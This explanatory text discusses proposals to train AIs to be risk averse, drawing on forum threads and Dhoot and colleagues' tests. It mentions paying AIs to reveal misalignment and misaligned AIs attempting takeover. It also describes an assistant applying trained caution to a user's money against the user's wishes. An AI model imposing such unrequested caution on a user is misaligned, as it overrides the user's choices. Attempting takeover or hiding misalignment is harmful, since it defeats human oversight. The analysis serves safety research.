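One use for such payments is to get AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *risk averse ais*, a commenter objects that this might reward AIs for becoming misaligned, just as paying workers to leave a union could lead some to join one. The reply is that the AIs would be paid before they report. This removes the perverse incentive only if the amount doesn't depend on what the AI reports, and then something other than money has to motivate honest reporting.

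The LessWrong thread *risk averse ais* considers whether risk-neutral AIs might be safer in one respect, because they might attempt a takeover while they were still likely to fail, which would warn people of the danger. The reply there is that people could dismiss a failed attempt as one company's isolated mistake. Excessive caution could also make an AI less useful for difficult work such as safety research, where the most valuable projects often fail.

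The proposal is compatible with deferring to users if it applies only to the assistant's own resources. An employee can be careful with her salary and still buy risky shares for a client who wants them. The proposal conflicts with deference only if the assistant also applies its trained caution to the user's money. Under Dhoot and colleagues' utility function, a 50% chance of a prize of any size is worth no more than 100 × ln(2), or about $69, so the assistant would take a sure $70 for its user over a 50% chance of $1 million.

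In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the trained caution carried over only weakly to choices about money for a user. They treat this as a limit on how well the training generalises, but a developer of a proxy agent would welcome it. The wording of the training could make the caution carry over more, because one of their descriptions applies the risk aversion to "the resources under my control", which include the user's savings when an assistant manages a portfolio.
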